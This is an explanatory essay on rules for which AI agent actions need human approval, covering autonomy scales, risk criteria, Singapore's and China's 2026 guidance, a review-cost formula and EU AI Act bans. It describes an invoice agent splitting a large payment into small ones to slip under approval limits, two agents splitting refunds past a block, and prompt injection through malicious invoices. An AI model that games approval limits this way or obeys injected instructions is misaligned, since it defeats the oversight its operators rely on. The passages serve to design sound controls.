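# Rules on which AI actions need human approval and which must never be automated

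## What approval rules are and where they came from

Approval rules for AI systems set out which actions a system may take alone, which a person must approve first, and which no system may take on its own authority. Companies write them into software settings and internal policies, and governments write them into laws and official guidance. Most of the recent rules concern AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software or machines, often many in a row, to reach a goal someone gave them.

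Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its supplier invoices. A longtime supplier emails an invoice for $300 of printer paper that matches a purchase order, and the agent pays it without human review. The next invoice is for $80,000. The agent matches it to a purchase order and prepares the payment, then waits for a finance manager to approve it. A later email asks the company to send all future payments for an existing supplier to a new bank account, a request fraudsters often make. The agent isn't allowed to make that change, so an employee phones the supplier and edits the record by hand. An agent may therefore take some actions on its own and others only with approval, while some must be left to a person. Much of the work of writing approval rules is deciding which actions belong in each group.

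Products on the market require human approval at different steps. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches a mailbox, reads PDF invoices, matches each to a known vendor and drafts a purchase invoice, all without approval. It needs a person's approval to create a new vendor or to turn a draft into a purchase invoice. The agents that Payouts.com launched in July 2026 also make payments. They work under spending limits, and a rule can require more than one sign-off for large payments (Bacudo, *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, 2026). *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a pilot by the payments companies BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which the invoice is approved before the agent goes to the supplier's portal to pay it.

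Microsoft also states that its agent never posts an invoice (enters it in the ledger) without explicit human approval. Despite the word "never", this is an approval requirement, not a ban. Prohibited automation is stricter, because no AI system may execute the action on its own authority, though a person may be allowed to take it. If an action only needs approval, the agent prepares it and runs it once a person clicks to approve, whereas a person must carry out any action that a company prohibits from being automated.

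Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, uses all three treatments for its own IT requests. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, such as password resets and access requests. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which runs only after an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and releasing software to live systems. The figures appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). They are one company's account of one fairly low-risk kind of work, and there is no reason to expect the same split in an accounts department.

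### The working parts

A language model by itself only produces text. To affect anything else, it needs software around it, which engineers call a harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) locates an agent's constraints and control points in the harness. The model issues a tool call, which is a single request to do something outside itself, such as run a command, send a message or make a payment. The harness can run the request, refuse it or hold it. An approval step holds an action until an authorised person, called the reviewer, allows, changes or refuses it.

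Escalation means passing a decision to someone with more authority or knowledge because the rule or the first decider cannot settle it. The $80,000 payment goes to the finance manager because a rule requires approval for large payments. When the agent cannot identify the supplier on an invoice, it has no rule to follow, so Microsoft's product stops and requests help. The two are easy to confuse because the same manager may well receive both requests in the same inbox, but the manager checks a proposal in the first case and has to work out an answer in the second.

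Such a system usually involves two organisations, a provider that supplies it and a deployer that uses it, and both make approval rules. Microsoft is the provider of Payables Agent, and a wholesaler that switches it on for its accounts staff is a deployer. Microsoft built in the mandatory approval for new vendors, while the wholesaler's administrators choose what the agent can access and which employees may give it invoices. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer.

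### What an agent can reach and how freely it decides

An approval rule makes sense only if you know what the agent could do without it. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act towards a goal. An invoice agent that can read the ledger but not write to it has a small action-space, even if it freely chooses what to read. If the same agent can also create vendors and release payments, its action-space is large, even if a clerk confirms every step.

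*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to act intentionally. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has a lot of autonomy but little agency, because its tools are limited. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for the user's feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

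The two accounts define autonomy somewhat differently. For Feng and colleagues, it is the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user. IMDA considers both the user's involvement and the agent's instructions. An agent that must follow a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment. An invoice agent that runs unattended through a fixed twelve-step checklist therefore has high autonomy under the first definition and moderate autonomy under the second. This difference matters because a company can make an agent safer by tightening the checklist or by adding a reviewer, but tightening the checklist reduces autonomy only under IMDA's definition.

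*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) formally separates an agent's permission to take part in an action from its independence to complete it. At one level of independence, the agent can only analyse and propose. At the next, it can carry out a consequential action once a human or an equivalent external check has confirmed it. Above that, it acts alone within set bounds, and at the top it can also delegate some of its authority to other agents. Permission to "handle payments" could sit at any of these levels, so a policy that grants it without specifying the level leaves unclear how much the agent may do alone.

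### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

People can oversee an agent before it acts (usually called "human in the loop"), while it acts ("human on the loop"), or after it has finished. The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If a finance manager must approve a payment beforehand and goes to lunch, the payment waits. If the manager can only watch payments and stop them, it goes through. A manager who reviews payments afterwards cannot prevent them, but can correct any mistakes that can still be fixed and change the rule.

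Payables Agent offers all three. A person approves new vendors in advance, users can stop a task during processing, and a timeline afterwards lists every step the agent took. Dayos relies on the last method for its automated tickets, with a designated reviewer auditing a sample every two weeks. That is defensible because every action in that tier can be reversed, such as granting someone access by mistake. A payment to a fraudster's account is much harder to recover, and an audit two weeks later would mostly help explain how it happened.

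IMDA warns that agents act so quickly that oversight may fail to detect and prevent an unauthorised action before it does harm. A stop button helps only if the person watching notices the problem in time to press it. Requiring approval beforehand avoids this problem by making the agent wait, but it causes delays, and reviewers become less attentive as requests pile up, which is known as approval fatigue.

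### Levels of automation and the two-person rule

Engineers were working on how to divide tasks between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were near the limits of safe depth and fully autonomous robots did not exist, so it was practical to have a computer run parts of a task under a person's supervision. The report set out a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at the highest the computer does everything and informs the human only if it decides to. The middle levels matter for approval rules because they already distinguish between human involvement before, during and after an action. At level five the computer carries out its chosen action if the human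 approves, at level six it gives the human time to stop the action, and at level seven it acts and then reports.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned the single ladder into a set of choices about which functions to automate and how far. They separated gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level of automation. The invoice agent, for example, could have near-complete automation for reading the PDF, somewhat less for matching it to a vendor, and a person handling the payment. They also argued that automation changes human work rather than merely replacing it. The clerk who used to enter invoices now checks the agent's entries, which takes a different skill. The levels of driving automation used for cars continue this line of thought, according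 to the short history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026).

Organisations had meanwhile developed approval rules for people. During the Cold War the US armed forces adopted a two-person rule for nuclear weapons, so that no individual had access alone. Accountants divide duties for the same reason, so the employee who adds a supplier to the books should not also approve its invoices and release the money. Spending limits let a junior manager commit the firm's money up to a set sum, and anything larger needs approval from someone more senior. These limits rest on delegated authority, the principle that an official or employee uses power granted by someone else, within stated bounds, and cannot pass on more than they hold.

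Much of this carries over to AI agents. IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent wider permissions than their own, which applies the old principle of delegation to software. The division of duties does not carry over automatically, because it depended on having several people. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (PYMNTS, 2026) says that an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments collapses decades of financial controls into one identity. A spending limit on that agent would still leave it with all three duties.

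### A scale based on the user's role

Feng and colleagues published a five-level scale with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It is based on what is left for the user to do, rather than on how much the machine does. Their own example is an agent that researches the economic impact of generative AI, but the table applies the levels to invoices.

| Level | User's role | An invoice agent at this level |
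|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee processes the invoices, and the agent looks up an order or suggests an account code on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Employee and agent share the batch, edit the same drafts, and the employee can take over any invoice |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and runs the payments, and consults the employee on preferences such as whom to pay early |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the employee only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off |
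| 5 | Observer | The agent pays everything, and the employee can read the log or shut the whole system down |

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. In their example, they produce all five versions with the same model, tools and computer. Developers can keep a very capable agent at level 1, and a weak one can run at level 5 on a simple, well-bounded task. This seems right, and it removes the common excuse that more capable systems must inevitably have more freedom. In practice, most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and metrics.

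The scale is a limited basis for approval rules because it rates the relationship between a user and an agent, whereas an approval rule applies to an action. The invoice agent from the opening example is at level 5 for printer paper and level 4 for the $80,000 payment, and for bank details it is not on the scale at all. Feng and colleagues also let the "user" be another AI agent, so anyone who wants a human approver has to write that into the rule. They concede that levels 4 and 5 may differ little, because an agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval poses similar risks to one that does it alone. How much an approval step reduces the risk then depends on the reviewer.

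### Why agents changed the problem

Older automation followed steps that a person had written down. In an undersea manipulator system under development at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator could program the arm to take a nut off a bolt by entering a short list of commands: grip, turn, pull back, test the resistance, repeat. The arm could fail at a step, such as by dropping the nut, but it could not decide to add a step of its own. Conventional invoice software also follows written steps, so whoever writes the approval rules can go through them one by one and mark those that need a signature.

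An agent decides its steps as it works. If asked to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices, it might search old emails for a missing order number, write to a supplier, correct a vendor's address and split a payment. The next day it might handle a similar invoice differently. Some agents operate a computer and browser directly, and IMDA points out that these can do anything a person could do with the same machine. Nobody can list all those actions in advance. At best, a company can list kinds of action, and something then has to judge which kind each tool call is when the agent makes it.

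A series of routine actions can be harmful when combined. Creating a vendor, approving a small invoice and releasing the payment are each routine, but doing all three for a supplier that does not exist amounts to theft. A rule applied to each tool call separately may allow all of them. Similarly, if the agent misreads a total early on, each later step can be correct given the wrong number. An attacker can also redirect an agent by hiding instructions in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that takes in invoices from strangers all day is an obvious target, so Microsoft tested its agent with malicious invoice content.

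Developers can tell an agent to seek approval before consequential actions, but it may still be hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this among their open questions. For example, an invoice agent may send dozens of harmless-looking emails a day to chase missing paperwork. If a supplier offers the rest of a shipment at a discount and the agent replies "yes, please go ahead", the company may then have a contract.

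## How actions are sorted by risk

An AI can use the same email tool to ask for a missing order number or to commit the company to a purchase, so approval rules have to distinguish actions by their consequences rather than by the tool. The six main criteria are whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm it could do, who would be harmed, whether the action is unusual, whether it has legal effect, and how much time there is to decide. Each criterion misclassifies some actions, so it is safer to combine several.

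According to IMDA, Dayos scored every type of ticket before its IT agent went live, based on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The company used the scores to decide which tickets the agent could close alone.

### Reversibility and size of harm

One criterion is whether an action can be reversed. An agent can reschedule a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it can't take back an email to an outsider. IMDA adds that a change to a record may be hard to reverse once it triggers obligations elsewhere, such as a sale. Deleting the invoice agent's go-ahead email from the sent folder would not stop the supplier from loading the truck.

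Reversibility can be too lenient a criterion. Dayos counts access requests as reversible, but someone wrongly given access to the payroll file may read it before an administrator withdraws the access. The criterion can also be too strict, since most irreversible actions are harmless. Sending a reminder about an order number is irreversible, for example, and a rule that required approval for everything irreversible would make a clerk review dozens of these reminders every day.

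IMDA suggests judging the size of a possible harm by asking how much error the field tolerates, whether the agent can see sensitive data, and whether it can change data or only read it. Companies often use an amount of money instead, because software can easily compare a number with a limit. The amount is a rough guide at best. An $80,000 payment to the right supplier causes no loss, while changing a supplier's bank details moves no money but could misdirect every later payment. Read-only access can also make an agent seem safer than it is, since an agent that can't alter the customer database can still leak it if it also sends data to outside services.

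### Who bears the harm

People differ in how much risk they accept, so IMDA suggests letting users set some boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount. This makes sense when users are risking their own money, but less so when the harm falls on someone else. For example, an accounts manager might let the agent hold back any payment it considers disputed. If the agent is wrong, the manager loses very little, but a small supplier may struggle to pay wages. There is a good case for stricter rules when the people at risk, like this supplier, didn't choose the agent and can't adjust it.

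This criterion needs to be combined with a measure of size, though, because it hardly separates actions on its own. Almost everything an invoice agent does affects a supplier, so a rule requiring approval for any action that affects an outsider would cover nearly all of its work.

### Unusual behaviour

A rule that holds unusual actions for human approval can catch some that nobody thought to list. IMDA's examples are an agent that opens a database outside the scope of its work and one that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median.

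An unusual action may be correct, such as taking a long route because a bridge is closed. The more serious problem is that harmful actions can look ordinary. A competent fraudster copies the layout, amount and timing of earlier invoices so that the new one won't stand out. The comparison also depends on the agent's history. If the agent has recorded freight costs as stationery since its first week, the correct entry will look odd. A newly installed agent has no history to compare with, and this is also when its owners know least about it.

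### Legal effect

Some actions change people's rights or obligations. IMDA recommends considering human approval for actions that may trigger liability and for final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law.

Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by the Singaporean bank OCBC, lets AI agents help prepare the decision on whether to accept a customer, but not make it. The agents read customers' tax filings, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo on where the customer's wealth came from. They can start work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and staff validate and approve the result. A person still takes the legally significant step, but the draft influences the decision. If an agent leaves a doubtful company out of the memo, an employee who relies on it may approve a customer they would have rejected after reading all the documents.

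Legal effect is also very common. Buying a box of pens makes a contract, and few companies want a manager to approve each such purchase. Legal effect can be hard to detect too, because an email's effect depends on its wording and on what the other side wrote earlier.

### Time available

Suppose the invoice agent notices at two in the morning that someone is sending payments to an unfamiliar account. If it has to wait for a manager, the money will be gone. Pausing all payments until the office opens does little harm, and the manager can lift the pause at nine. So a lack of time is a reason to let an agent take a protective step that people can easily reverse.

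Urgency is a poor reason to let an agent do anything else. Fraudsters invent deadlines, commonly "pay today or we cancel the order", and an agent can also run short of time because it started late. Dayos's question about whether human review is feasible also needs care, because being too fast to review doesn't make an action safer. If the action is also severe and hard to reverse, the company should slow it down or keep it away from the agent.

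### How small actions add up to a large one

All six criteria usually apply to one action at a time, so an agent could bypass approval by splitting a large action into smaller ones. For example, if payments under $5,000 need no approval, an agent could settle an $80,000 bill in 17 payments of about $4,700 without a manager seeing any of them.

An agent may split a large payment to get under a limit even if nobody intends it to. If it is told to clear the backlog by Friday, it may find that small payments go through at once while large ones wait, so splitting the bill is faster. IMDA describes a similar conflict between two agents, in which a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Two half-sized refunds would get past the block. Someone outside the company can also exploit a limit deliberately by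 sending a series of modest invoices.

Risky actions that don't involve money can also be split into small, routine steps. Looking up one customer's address is routine, but an agent that does it for every customer in turn has copied the customer list. Similarly, an agent that deletes ten thousand old files may destroy an archive, even if deleting any one of them would just be tidying up.

The usual remedy is to limit totals as well as single actions, but each kind of total leaves a gap. A daily limit allows payments spread over a fortnight, a limit per supplier allows payments to five suppliers that share a bank account, and a limit per agent allows two agents to spend twice as much. A limit on the total that reaches one bank account from all agents over several weeks is harder to get around. When the total reaches that limit, the reviewer needs to see the whole series of payments, because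 the last $40 payment will look fine on its own.

A reviewer can also approve the plan instead of each step. IMDA suggests this for complex tasks and notes that editing the plan may be more productive than simply accepting or rejecting it. A reviewer would have reason to question a plan to "pay this supplier $80,000 in 17 parts", but not any one of the 17 payments. However, agents can drift from an earlier plan, so something still has to check their actions against the approved plan.

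### Singapore's approval triggers

IMDA turns several of these criteria into a list of points at which an organisation should consider requiring approval. The list has four entries:

- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- outlier or atypical behaviour
- limits that users set for themselves

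The list is advice, and organisations choose how to apply it. Following it literally would be unworkable because it includes payments and communications as irreversible actions, so an agent would need approval to buy $300 of printer paper or ask a supplier for an order number. In the same framework, IMDA also describes a more independent arrangement in which an agent needs approval only for payments above a set amount. That is closer to what most companies would want, but they have to set the amount themselves.

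Most of the list concerns what could go wrong, and only the entry on atypical behaviour concerns how likely that is. IMDA covers likelihood earlier, when an organisation decides whether a job suits an agent. Errors become more likely if the task is complex, if the agent chooses its own steps, if several agents interact, or if outside material exposes the agent to prompt injection. Those factors ought to affect the approval rule too. A $4,000 payment based on a PDF emailed by a stranger deserves more scrutiny than the same payment based on the company's own records, but a rule that depends only on the amount will treat them alike.

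### China's three kinds of decision

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full English translation. Most of the document's 38 items are industrial policy, covering research, technical standards, online registries that would give agents digital identities, and 19 areas of use, from farming to the courts. Ten items deal with safety and governance, and two of those matter most for sorting actions by risk.

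Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions only users may make, decisions that need a user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make on its own. Users must keep the right to know about autonomous actions and the final say over them, and agents must not exceed what the user authorised. The first category corresponds to prohibited automation. Singapore's list has no such category, although Dayos created one for itself.

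The agencies did not assign any actions to the three classes or explain whether users must give authorisation each time. If a user once ticks a box that allows payments under $500, a later $300 payment could count as either authorised or autonomous. It is also unclear how the final say over autonomous actions would work in practice, because it means little once an irreversible action is complete. To make it meaningful, a developer would have to add a delay, a way to stop the action, or a way to undo it.

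An agent can also manipulate a person into authorising an action, a problem item 5 touches on. The agencies warn against agents that use humanlike behaviour or data advantages to exploit people, and they single out addiction and emotional dependence among children and the elderly. If an agent talks a lonely pensioner into approving a purchase, a rule that checks only for consent would allow it.

Item 11 sorts by sector. For sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to determine which uses are permissible and apply measures such as filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields, such as entertainment and office work, they rely on companies' self-assessments, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. A sector is easy to identify but is a crude measure of risk. An agent that summarises meetings at a bank falls in a sensitive sector although it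 can do little damage, and the invoice agent counts as lower-risk office work although it can send $80,000 to a thief.

A Chinese industry guide requires human review of operations on funds in financial services. In healthcare, an agent's advice on diagnosis and treatment may not replace a licensed doctor. The news site Xinhuanet, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and others published the guide in June 2026, according to *Safety Grading and Construction Guide for Assistant Agents Released* (Cao and Xiang, 2026). The guide's five safety levels rate how well an agent resists attacks and keeps records, so a high rating does not determine which actions it may take alone.

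### The legal force of the Chinese document

Commentators describe the Opinions differently. Geopolitechs writes that sensitive sectors "will face" filing, testing and recalls, which sounds like a settled legal duty, while HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls the Opinions guidelines.

The official wording supports the weaker reading. In the Chinese text that Sinocism reproduces beside a translation, the preamble's stated purpose is to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy and promote the orderly use and development of agents. The preamble cites no statute as its basis. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) also describes the document as a concrete measure for carrying out that policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents*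 (2026), on the Chinese government's website, uses the term "implementation guidelines". The document's 38 items contain no penalties and no start date for duties. The closest thing to a sanction is a voluntary credit-rating scheme in item 14, under which industry bodies could discipline companies for conduct such as false advertising.

The Opinions are therefore best understood as a policy document that sets out what government departments should work on. On this text alone, a company that ignored the three classes would not break a law. Item 11 requires regulators to follow existing laws, and AI legislation is a separate item in the State Council's 2026 legislative plan, as *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* notes.

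Although the Opinions aren't binding, regulators could plausibly use them as a yardstick when they assess companies. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained in CCTV News's *AI Safety Governance, Upgraded Again* (2026) that regulators can use TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) this way, though it isn't binding either. TC260, a national standards committee, published the framework in September 2026. It grades risks by where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it. More specific measures are also appearing. In November the industry ministry moved to tighten its control over which agent devices may connect to networks, according to China.com.cn's *Industry Ministry: Strengthen Network-Access Management of Agent Devices* (2026). Progress on sorting agents by risk has been slower. In October Beijing's city government was still only "exploring" a tiered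 system of supervision, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Ten Measures to Make Agents More Capable* (2026).

HKU contrasts China's top-down approach with Singapore's bottom-up one. The contrast is fair for sectors, since Chinese regulators are to decide which uses to permit in sensitive sectors. The difference is small for individual actions, because both schemes leave most of the sorting to whoever builds or uses the agent.

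| Action by the invoice agent | Under Singapore's list | Under China's three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a supplier for an order number | Approval only if the company counts every email as irreversible | Probably autonomous |
| Pay $300 for printer paper | Approval only if the company counts every payment as irreversible | Authorised or autonomous, depending on whether a standing permission counts |
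| Pay $80,000 | Approval | Probably needs authorisation |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Approval, as an edit to sensitive data | Needs authorisation or reserved to the user |

### A threshold for review

Neither scheme gives an amount above which a payment should need approval. A company can work one out from four quantities: the chance p that an action is wrong, the loss L if a wrong action goes through, the catch rate d, which is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the cost c of one review. The review cost includes the reviewer's time, the delay, and the cost of good actions that the reviewer refuses by mistake.

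If nobody reviews the action, the expected loss is p × L. If someone does, the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the wrong actions, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the company also pays c. Review is worthwhile when the second total is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × L > c

Put differently, review pays when L is greater than c ÷ (p × d).

In an example with invented figures, the invoice agent gets one payment in a thousand wrong, so p is 0.1%. A review costs $5: $3 for four minutes of a clerk's time, $1 for the average delay and $1 for the occasional good payment that the clerk refuses. If the clerk is attentive and catches 90% of wrong payments, review saves money on average when the possible loss is above about $5,600. If the clerk mostly clicks "approve" and catches only 15%, the threshold rises to about $33,000.

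Reviewing the $300 payment for printer paper is not worthwhile even with the attentive clerk, because the review costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of only 27 cents. Reviewing the $80,000 payment is worthwhile with either clerk, since it prevents an expected loss of $72 with the attentive one and $12 with the careless one. For a $20,000 payment, review is worthwhile only with the attentive clerk, because it prevents an expected loss of $18 with that clerk and $3 with the careless one. These examples assume that the company loses the full amount of a wrong payment. If it usually recovers half, L is half the amount of the invoice.

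The formula also shows how the six criteria relate. A reversible action has a smaller L, and one with legal effect often has a larger L. Unusual behaviour suggests a higher p. Urgency raises c, because delay costs more. Requests to change bank details have a high p and a large L. If 5% of them are fraudulent and each fraud costs $50,000, even the careless clerk's review is worth $375.

Splitting a bill into smaller payments is a problem here too. Each of the 17 payments of $4,700 falls below the attentive clerk's threshold, so under the formula none is worth reviewing. But if the bill is fraudulent, all 17 payments are lost. L should therefore be $80,000, which easily justifies one $5 review of the whole bill.

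A company can also review too much. Even when it can afford the $5 to review a low-stakes action, too many reviews can cause approval fatigue, which lowers d for the important requests too. Suppose many small requests reduce the clerk's catch rate from 90% to 80%. For a company that makes fifty $80,000 payments a month, that adds $400 a month in expected losses, on top of the cost of the extra reviews.

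### Where the formula breaks down

The main practical difficulty is that companies rarely know p. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 payments without a known error. If its true error rate were 0.3%, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of such a clean run. At that rate the attentive clerk's threshold would be about $1,900 instead of $5,600. The record also leaves out errors that nobody noticed, and p can change overnight when the provider updates the model or a fraudster discovers the mailbox. The threshold moves a lot in response:

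| Chance that a payment is wrong (p) | Threshold if d = 0.9 | Threshold if d = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $56,000 | $333,000 |
| 0.1% | $5,600 | $33,000 |
| 1% | $560 | $3,300 |

It can help to ask how reliable the agent would have to be for review to be a waste. For an $80,000 payment and an attentive clerk, the agent would have to make fewer than one error in about 14,000 payments. A company without evidence of such a record should review the payment, even if it doesn't know p precisely. This method works less well when L is also unknown, as with the email that might have made a contract.

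Errors may also occur together. Consider 1,000 payments of $300 each, with p at 0.1%. If the errors are independent, about one payment will be wrong and the company will lose about $300. If they share a cause, such as a faulty update that makes the agent misread every account number, there is one chance in a thousand that all the payments are wrong and the company loses $300,000. The formula gives an expected loss of $300 in both cases, although a $300,000 loss could close a small business. Shared causes are likely when an organisation builds many agents on the same underlying model, which the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) identifies as a source of systemic vulnerability.

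A small sample will often reveal shared errors. If all 1,000 payments are wrong and a careless clerk checks 20 before the batch goes out, the clerk has about a 96% chance of catching at least one. Checking the sample costs $100, compared with $5,000 for the whole batch. The calculation assumes that the clerk's misses are independent, which is optimistic. A forged invoice that deceives the agent may deceive the clerk for the same reason, particularly if the clerk sees only the PDF that the agent saw. Phoning the supplier is a better check because the information comes from a separate source.

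Expected loss is least useful for catastrophes. If an action has a one in ten million chance of causing $10 billion of damage, a review with a 90% catch rate prevents an expected loss of $900 and is well worth $5. But a company with $10 million in assets can't lose more than $10 million. The review is worth only 90 cents to the company, so it would skip the review and leave other people to bear nearly all of the risk. Using the full damage for L corrects this, but the formula still only compares running the action with review and running it without. It doesn't address whether the agent should have the power to take the action at all.

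The formula also handles people's rights poorly. Suppose an agent decides on $200 hardship grants and wrongly refuses 1% of applicants. If reviewers catch 90% of these errors, reviewing a decision costs $5 and prevents an expected loss of $1.80, so the formula recommends no review. The organisation keeps the savings, while the applicants it wrongly refused bear the loss. If most of them belong to one ethnic group, a low average error rate does not excuse the disparity. The organisation could raise L until the formula recommends review, but it would then be choosing L to fit a decision it had already made on other grounds.

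## Actions that must never be automated

A company can use the threshold formula to decide whether an action needs human review. Some rules remove that choice by prohibiting an AI system from having a certain power at all, however rarely it would make a mistake.

A prohibited practice is a use of AI that nobody may carry out, even with a person's approval. For example, software that watches clerks through their webcams and infers whether they are bored or stressed is generally illegal in the European Union. The accounts manager's approval would not make it legal, because the harm comes from the use itself and not from the lack of a person in charge. Prohibited automation covers lawful actions that are reserved for people, such as changing bank details, which the invoice agent may not do.

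A company that confuses prohibited practices with prohibited automation may set up an approval process for something illegal. It may also ban work that people still need to do themselves, such as updating a supplier's bank account when the supplier really has changed banks.

### Practices that approval can't make lawful

The best-known list of prohibited practices is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. In its original form it covers:

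- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm
- scoring people on their social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
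- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of the entries are prohibited outright, but two depend partly on what people do. The ban on crime prediction is limited by the word "solely", so police may still use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, provided the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The same software could therefore be illegal for flagging a stranger as a future burglar but legal for helping a detective who already has fingerprints.

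Live identification is on the list of bans, but its entry is closer still to an approval rule because much of it concerns who may approve an exception. Police may use live identification for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, which is more demanding than a sign-off from a police manager because the approver is outside the police. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. Nobody may make a decision that legally harms a person based solely on the system's output, a limit that resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

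The EU added two bans in 2026. They cover AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including "nudifier" apps, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

An image falls outside the first ban if the person depicted consents to it. Consent from the user, the user's employer or the app's developer makes no difference. A child's consent could not make abuse material lawful, but the second ban allows a "without right" defence under national law, which can cover people with a legal justification for handling such material.

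According to Orrick, the new bans also cover systems not built for this purpose if their developers could reasonably foresee such output, users can reproduce it, and reasonable, effective safeguards are missing. A general image generator could therefore break the law because its provider failed to block such output. Asking users to confirm that they have permission would help only if it counted as an effective safeguard, and a tick box probably doesn't.

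The same amendments delayed many of the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to provide human oversight. For uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU kept its bans in force and added to them, while giving companies more time to arrange oversight of permitted uses. This sequence makes some sense, because a company can stop doing something faster than it can design a good approval step.

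### Arguments for rules without exceptions

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the longest-running debate about reserving actions for humans is about military actions. The clearest case of prohibited automation is the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The rule prohibits only machines from making that decision, so a president may still lawfully make it.

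One argument for an absolute rule is that some mistakes would do too much harm for anyone to learn by trial and error. A company can estimate its invoice agent's error rate from thousands of payments and absorb a few losses. There is no comparable record of nuclear crises, so a claim that an AI system would make fewer mistakes than a president must rely on simulations and on guesses about how well they match reality. Even an accurate estimate would not reduce the harm from a single error.

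People also make catastrophic mistakes, and the same lack of evidence applies to them, but this doesn't justify removing the person from a launch decision. Requiring a person to agree before a launch adds a separate check, which is useful if people and machines tend to fail in different ways. The check is less useful if the person sees only what the machine displays, since both can then make the same mistake.

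A different argument concerns moral responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow considered an autonomous weapon that commits what would otherwise be a war crime. He argued that it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who couldn't predict the act, or the commander, who didn't choose it, and pointless to blame the machine. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for a death in war.

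A legislature can make the commander responsible for whatever the weapon does, which is the usual reply, but that only determines who goes on trial. It doesn't mean that anyone judged that this particular person should die, and a commander who had no realistic chance to make that judgment is more of a scapegoat than a decision-maker. How much this matters depends on whether you think human judgment is valuable in itself or only because it tends to prevent mistakes. Someone who holds the second view should change their mind about requiring it if machines turn out to make fewer mistakes.

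Another argument for absolute rules is that they resist pressure better in practice. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a simple limit in war, while "some gas" leads to disputes over how much, where and in what circumstances. A ban with exceptions likewise leads people to argue that their case qualifies, and they will be most persuasive in an emergency, when there is least time to check their claims.

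Even a careful exception process can perform badly when few requests are real emergencies. Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 urgent requests to suspend a ban, and 10 of them describe real emergencies. The official in charge grants all 10 but also mistakenly grants 5% of the other 990, which adds about 50 bad exceptions. Allowing exceptions then does more good than harm only if the benefit of acting in a real emergency is more than about five times the damage from a mistaken exception. The benefit of changing bank details immediately isn't that large, because a genuine supplier can usually wait a day.

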